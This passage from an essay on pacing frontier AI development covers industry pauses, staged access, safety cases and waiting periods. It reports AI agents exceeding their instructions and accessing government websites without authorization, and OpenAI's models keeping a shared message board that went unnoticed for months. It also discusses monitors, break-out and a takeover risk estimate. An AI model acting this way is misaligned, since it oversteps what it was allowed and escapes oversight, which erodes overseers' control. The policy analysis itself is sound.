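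A company that takes longer risks losing ground to its rivals. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

Companies have sometimes slowed down anyway. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported in August that OpenAI was slowing development and releases because of security and alignment concerns. In September the company paused training of its most advanced models and disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. Days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*,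 Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

These events show that persistence was still causing trouble two months later, but nobody has established whether they involved the model from the July account, so we can't conclude that the July repairs failed. They also count in favor of iteration, because OpenAI acted on what it had seen and stopped, as Mowshowitz wanted developers to do.

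Christiano now wants companies to stop sooner. In the November interview, he put the risk that AI takes over within a year at around 10% and said companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now" until they can protect their models and research secrets, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. If another country stole a very powerful model, he argued, the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong. I think this is consistent with his reply to Yudkowsky, because people can learn from experiments only if they have time to run them and can stop when the results are bad.

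### Staged access, safety cases and waiting periods

Developers have tried to combine preparation with learning from use in several ways. The simplest is staged access, in which a small group uses a model first and more people get access after each review. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. But small trials can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of exposing it, while a million sessions would produce about 10 failures. Each time access expands, the model is therefore being tested again, and developers have to keep monitoring it and be able to withdraw it.

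A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't cause a catastrophe while 200 employees use it on an isolated network. The case might rest on three further claims: the model is too weak to break out, monitors would catch an attempt, and staff could shut the model down in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a test result, a record of past use or, for the isolation software, a formal proof.

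A safety case states its assumptions, as a proof does, so reviewers know what to check again when the model or its setting changes. The Ariane 5 partners needed such a statement of assumptions when they reused software from Ariane 4. A program can check a proof, but people have to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough.

Regulators could forbid a company to train or deploy a stronger model until its safety measures had improved to match. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says people will inevitably dispute decisions to block a model while the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he still thinks governments should have the power to block one. A limit on computing power seems easier to verify, but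 it restricts safe and dangerous research alike.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed more time between steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up in November included three measures:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
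- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment.
- He proposed a law under which all frontier companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and longer if a qualified agency decided so.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A skeptical commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving to the next stage as usual. Another replied that the company had also moved researchers from capabilities to safety.

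The AI Futures Project estimated from its model that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods would gain more time. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

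| Waiting period after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A waiting period delays research by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 14 / 1.2 = 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. During a 60-day wait, they lose 10 days. Over 10 models, they lose 23 days with 14-day waits and 100 days with 60-day waits.

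These forecasts are very uncertain. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement is weak evidence. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Still, as Gould and Bostock point out, the gains are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might add.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost laughably inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop, not just slow down. Lifland considers the wait useful practice, but he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full stop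 neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The forecasts measure delay, but a waiting period also gives people a chance to find a new model's faults before it helps build its successor. How much they find depends on how closely they look and how quickly the faults appear. OpenAI's models had their shared message board for months before anyone noticed, so 14 days may often be too short, and even 90 days might be.
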